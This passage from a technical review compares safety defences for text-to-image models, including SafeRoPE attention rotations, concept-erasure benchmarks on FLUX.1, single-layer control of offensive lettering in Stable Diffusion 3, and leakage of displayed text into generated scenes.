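Suppose queries and keys have three coordinates, the first two span the unsafe subspace, and $A$ corresponds to a turn of 90 degrees. The query (3, 0, 4) has a risk of 9/25, or 0.36, so its unsafe part turns by 0.36 × 90 = 32.4 degrees and the query becomes (2.53, 1.61, 4). Its dot product with an unchanged key of (1, 0, 0) falls from 3 to 2.53. The query (4, 0, 3) has a higher risk of 0.64, so its unsafe part turns by 57.6 degrees and its dot product with the same key falls from 4 to 2.14.

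SafeRoPE keeps the unsafe part at its full length, whereas CASteer at strength 1 would remove it. SafeRoPE changes which tokens match one another but doesn't change the values. Training increases the difference between the rotated and original models' predictions on unsafe prompts and reduces it on everyday captions. On unsafe prompts, this objective rewards any departure from the original prediction, whether or not the result is a good safe picture.

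The table gives the percentage of FLUX.1-dev pictures that still showed the concept. Unsafe-1K is an adversarial set that Yang and colleagues compiled. The FID is for the models that target nudity.

| Method | Nudity, Unsafe-1K | Nudity, I2P | Gore | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.8 | 10.3 | 68.1 | 76.8 |
| DES | 23.3 | 10.1 | 52.6 | 76.9 |
| UCE | 23.0 | 7.8 | 25.2 | 76.8 |
| EraseAnything | 21.5 | 7.5 | 35.6 | 76.5 |
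| SLD | 21.2 | 8.2 | 43.8 | 76.6 |
| ESD | 18.6 | 9.2 | 32.9 | 76.6 |
| Random rotations | 35.2 | 8.9 | 26.0 | 75.6 |
| SafeRoPE | 15.4 | 7.0 | 15.5 | 68.9 |

SafeRoPE had the lowest rate in every column, but its lead on nudity is uncertain. SafeRoPE and EraseAnything differ by only about four pictures on the 854 I2P prompts. SafeRoPE's lead is larger on Unsafe-1K, but its training prompts came from the same set. UCE reduced unsafe output on FLUX.1, so an edit designed for cross-attention can have some effect in a joint-attention model.

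Random rotations hardly reduced nudity on Unsafe-1K, which suggests that the learned directions matter for nudity. For gore, random rotations worked about as well as UCE and achieved most of SafeRoPE's improvement. The gore test is also cruder, because it used only 99 prompts and judged each picture by its CLIP similarity to a short description of gore.

The number of directions in the subspace also matters. The rate on Unsafe-1K was 34.0% with two directions and 21.6% with ten, and with ten the rate on I2P rose to 11.1%, slightly above that of the undefended model. Rotations learned on FLUX.1-dev also worked on FLUX.1-schnell, a related model that needs only five steps. They lowered its rate on Unsafe-1K from 41.9% to 23.6%, while rotations learned on FLUX.1-schnell itself lowered it to 14.6%.

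These tests and the FLUX.1 tests of AEGIS come from two papers that share three authors at Fudan University, so they aren't from independent laboratories. Each paper compares its authors' own method with other people's methods, which the authors ran themselves.

### Which layers write words into the picture?

Newer models can write legible words, including offensive ones, and defences designed for unsafe scenes often miss them. Kumar, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Beautiful Images, Toxic Words*, generated pictures with offensive lettering and checked them with Stable Diffusion's safety filter. The filter flagged 46.45% of pictures from FLUX and 33.18% from Stable Diffusion 3. Reading the lettering with text-recognition software and classifying it raised these shares to 90.83% and 76.43%. Safe-CLIP, which retrains the text encoder, altered harmless lettering almost as much as offensive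 lettering (2.75 versus 2.77 on a measure of spelling changes).

Staniszewski and colleagues looked for the layers that determine which words appear in an image. They ran a model on one prompt and stored the text keys and values from every attention layer. They then ran it on a prompt with a different word and replaced the text keys and values in one layer at a time. If the stored word appeared in the image, that layer controlled the lettering. They found one such layer out of 24 in Stable Diffusion 3, which uses joint attention, and three out of 70 in SDXL.

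In Stable Diffusion 3, the replacement weakened the original word more reliably than it produced the new one. The score for matching the original word fell from 0.544 to 0.266, while the score for the new word rose only from 0.231 to 0.333. When the stored prompt also described a different scene, the picture kept the original scene, so the layer seems to use mainly the part of the prompt that specifies the lettering.

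A defender can use this by giving only that layer a safe version of the prompt. Staniszewski and colleagues tested this on 400 prompts that each contained an offensive word. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 3. Toxicity is a classifier's score for the lettering, and SSIM measures similarity to the original picture, where 1 means identical.

| Method | Toxicity | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
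| Safe prompt in one layer | 0.018 | 0.70 |
| Safe prompt in all layers | 0.015 | 0.51 |
| Negative prompt | 0.407 | 0.53 |
| SLD | 0.571 | 0.86 |

Changing one layer removed almost as much offensive lettering as changing the whole prompt and kept more of the original picture. SLD preserved the picture best but left much of the offensive lettering. The one-layer method depends on a language model to find the offensive words in the prompt. Kumar and colleagues note that some phrases become offensive only next to a particular image, and checking the prompt alone would miss those.

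### When the words change the scene

Li and colleagues found that text meant only for display can alter the rest of the picture. In one example, the prompt asked for a bus station with a sign that mentioned a brown leather suitcase, and a suitcase also appeared in the scene.

The leakage test used 60 harmless goals, such as adding a dog or changing the scene to a beach at sunset, with six prompts for each. The goal appeared only in the words to be displayed in the image, not in the description of the scene. After generation, a program covered the lettering, and a vision-language model scored whether the rest of the picture met the goal. A score above 0.5 counted as leakage. In a check against human ratings, 97.41% of the cases above this threshold were genuine, and the model found 82.06% of all genuine cases.

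| Model | Share of words rendered correctly | Average leakage score | Goals that leaked at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.2-dev | 0.556 | 0.644 | 95.0% |
| Qwen-Image | 0.573 | 0.535 | 91.7% |
| Z-Image-Turbo | 0.737 | 0.379 | 78.3% |
| LongCat-Image | 0.740 | 0.382 | 71.7% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 0.921 | 0.727 | 98.3% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 0.943 | 0.669 | 98.3% |

The last column exaggerates how often leakage happens in ordinary use, because one success in six attempts is enough to count. The average scores are a better guide, and they are still high. In a control test with other words on the same signs, no picture scored above 0.5, so the scenes don't explain the result. Poor lettering doesn't explain it either, since two commercial models, OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, wrote most words correctly and still had the highest average scores.

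Leakage weakens prompt rewriting as a safeguard, because a rewriter tends to preserve the words the user wants displayed, and unsafe meaning can pass through with them. Leakage may also limit the one-layer method, because the other layers still receive the offensive word and its meaning could affect the scene through them. Staniszewski and colleagues scored only the lettering for toxicity, so their test would not have detected such an effect.

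Li and colleagues also found that in FLUX.2-dev, estimates of the finished picture showed the scene taking shape before the letters became legible. They therefore masked the parts of the text embedding that mattered most for the displayed words, but only during the first 20 denoising steps. On 120 unsafe prompts, the leakage rate fell from 97.5% to 65.0%, while the share of correctly written words stayed about the same (0.764 to 0.771). On two sets of harmless prompts, that share fell from 0.985 to 0.950 and from 0.937 to 0.867.

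Joint attention may not be the cause of the leakage. The study does not compare its results with cross-attention models, because the ones considered rendered text too poorly. FLUX.2-dev's text encoder may also already mix the displayed words with the description of the scene.

### What carries over from cross-attention

In models with joint attention, attention still carries information from the text to the image, and some parts of the network have specialised roles. The best evidence is the experiment on lettering in Stable Diffusion 3, because it changed only one layer's text keys and values. The evidence from AEGIS and SafeRoPE on unsafe scenes is weaker. Both selected heads that respond to unsafe content, and changing those heads reduced that content, but neither result shows that most of it passes through those heads.

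In joint-attention models, the text also seems to influence the scene early, since masking the displayed words for the first 20 steps reduced leakage in FLUX.2-dev. *EraseAnything++* (2026) likewise takes its attention features from early, noisy steps because, according to the paper, the content's structure is most prominent there. However, these findings don't establish how late a safeguard can act in these models.

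The assumption that the text embedding stays fixed does not hold in joint-attention models. Their text tokens may gain or lose unsafe meaning during generation, so cleaning the embedding at the start guarantees less. Researchers could test this by cleaning the embedding of an unsafe prompt and then preventing the text tokens from attending to the image tokens. If this produced fewer unsafe pictures than cleaning alone and left harmless pictures intact, the text tokens had probably been picking up unsafe content from the image and passing it on.
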